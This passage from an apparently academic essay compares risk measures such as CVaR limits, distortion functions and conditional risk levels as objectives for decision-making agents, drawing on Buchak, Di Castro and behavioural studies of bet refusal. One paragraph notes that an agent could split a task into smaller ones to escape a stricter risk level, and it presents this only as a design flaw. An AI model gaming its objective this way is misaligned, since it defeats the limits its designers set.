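An agent that must commit before the toss therefore chooses B and has a prospect worth 36. An agent that can wait until after the toss will take the 75 if it wins, so its prospect is worth only 30. The second agent would pay up to 6 to avoid seeing the coin before it chooses. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information of this kind.

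Buchak's replies start by distinguishing two ways an agent can handle its own later choices. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the 75 and plans around that. A resolute agent decides on B at the start and sticks to it. The sophisticated agent may pay to commit itself in advance, and the resolute agent acts against its later preference, but Buchak denies that either behavior proves the agent irrational. She also accepts that turning down free evidence can be rational, and builds an account of rational faith on that idea.

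For software, the resolute answer is more convincing, provided nobody restarts the planner partway through. The same condition applies to static CVaR.

Even with this repair, the same utility and distortion curves apply to every task, whether or not the agent knows the odds. At very small stakes the utility curve is almost straight, so the distortion alone determines the choice, and the agent again refuses to bet pennies if g(0.5) is above 0.524. The designer also has to specify where the agent starts on the utility curve, unless the utility is exponential.

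### An average with a limit on the tail

A designer could instead maximise the average return among policies whose worst outcomes are acceptable. Suppose CVaR at 0.01 must be at least −100. The values for A, B and C are 60, 0 and −500, so the limit excludes C, and the agent picks B because its average of 90 is higher than A's.

Because the limit is an amount of money, the agent's choices now depend on the stakes. If all returns are a tenth as large, C's CVaR at 0.01 is −50, and the agent picks C. It also accepts the even bet only if the possible loss is at most $100, a cutoff that no distortion measure could produce on its own.

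Di Castro and colleagues train agents on an objective of this form, but instead of enforcing a hard limit, they subtract a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit. As the multiplier on the penalty rises, the solution approaches the one a hard limit would give. Their method works with almost any risk measure, including ones that aren't coherent. In the gambling example, they estimate the risk function from simulated bankruptcies instead of picking one from a list.

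A hard limit also has drawbacks. The agent ignores risk as long as a policy meets the limit, so it would swap B for a policy with an average of 90.1 and a CVaR of −100. It would reject a policy with a CVaR of −101, however high its average. If no policy meets the limit, the designer needs another rule.

A CVaR limit also averages the losses in the tail without giving extra weight to the largest ones, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing about $2 million would pass the limit above. The designer can add another limit for more extreme losses, such as no more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than $10,000. Each added limit brings the objective closer to a full description of what the designer will tolerate.

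A mean-CVaR objective fixes how much average return the agent will give up for a given improvement in its tail, but not how bad the tail may be. A designer can instead limit the tail directly, in which case the average return given up varies from task to task. The limit is easier to justify for a firm that would fail after a certain loss.

### Letting the level vary

The remaining fix is to use a different risk level in each situation, or to apply the same level separately within each one. Liu, Liu and Wei do the second with conditional distortion riskmetrics, where the agent always uses the same distortion function but applies it to the probabilities within the current scenario.

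Suppose 10% of days are stormy, and C fails on a tenth of those days and never in calm weather. Its overall failure rate is still 1%. Its CVaR at 0.1 is 49 over all days, 110 on calm days and −500 on stormy days. An agent that applies the measure separately to calm and stormy days runs C in calm weather and A in storms, which returns 105 on average with no failures. An agent that applied CVaR at 0.1 to all days together would be indifferent between this plan and running A every day, because the worst tenth of days returns 60 under both.

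This helps when the scenarios are natural and the agent can observe them, but within each scenario the measure is still insensitive to scale. To account for the stakes, the level itself has to change with them, for example from α = 0.5 for tasks that can lose at most $100 to α = 0.05 for larger ones. Such a rule gives up translation invariance, since a small bonus could move a task across the $100 line and change its level.

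The agent may also be able to influence which level applies. If the parts of a split task count as separate tasks, the agent can escape the stricter level for large tasks by splitting one into two small ones. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide what counts as a task. When an agent chooses between situations, such as whether to drive into a storm, it also needs a measure that covers both. A fixed rule for setting levels is more flexible than a fixed level, but the designer has to answer more questions to specify it and run more tests to check it.

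### When the stated tolerance is wrong

All of these arguments depend on the designer's stated tolerance being right, so that the measure should be chosen to fit it. Sometimes it is more plausible that the tolerance is wrong and should be revised to fit the measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a view on which anyone who acts for someone else must follow an external standard for taking risks, whatever that person's own attitude to risk. Defenders of expected utility argue for such a standard from axioms of rational choice and from the long-run results of following those axioms. If a person's attitude to risk is only a strategy for getting money or health, and the strategy rests on a mistake, copying it does not help that person.

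Bleichrodt and colleagues found strong evidence that some refusals to gamble come from how the choice is described. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, and 88% refused. In a later pair of questions, they described nearly the same final amounts in two ways. The safe option was chosen by 78% when the description included a possible loss and by 62% when it mentioned only gains. In their experiment, a dislike of losses relative to a reference point explained the refusals, while the curvature of utility and the weighting of probabilities did not. Most theorists regard such dependence on wording as irrational. A fixed measure applied to final returns removes it, and a designer who saw both descriptions would probably want that.

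Wealthy people also refuse small bets that their other risks should make trivial. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In the survey, 71% refused a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. The value of $100,000 in a share index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 in a single day. Under the conditions that Mu and colleagues analyse, anyone who prefers more money to less and takes such background risks into account must accept small favourable bets. People who refuse them are probably judging each bet alone. A designer who builds this habit into an agent's objective makes the agent turn down thousands of small gains for no benefit.

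This weakens only part of the stakes argument. It gives a reason to override a designer's caution about small bets, but not about losses that would ruin the firm, because that caution remains however the choice is worded. It also gives no reason to reject a probability limit tied to a real event, such as the loss of a licence. Developers could misuse it to dismiss as a mistake any risk tolerance that gets in the way of a profitable agent, including the tolerance of people who would bear the losses.

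Showing designers what their answers imply can help separate mistakes from real preferences. A designer who rejects C and chooses a spectral measure should be told that the agent will also reject an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $1.10, judged alone. One who chooses CVaR at 0.1 should be told that the agent will accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing nearly $5 million to earn an extra $50. If the designer accepts the consequence, they can keep the measure. If they would rather change their original answer, that answer was a poor guide to their tolerance. If they reject the consequence but keep their answer, the measure has to change.
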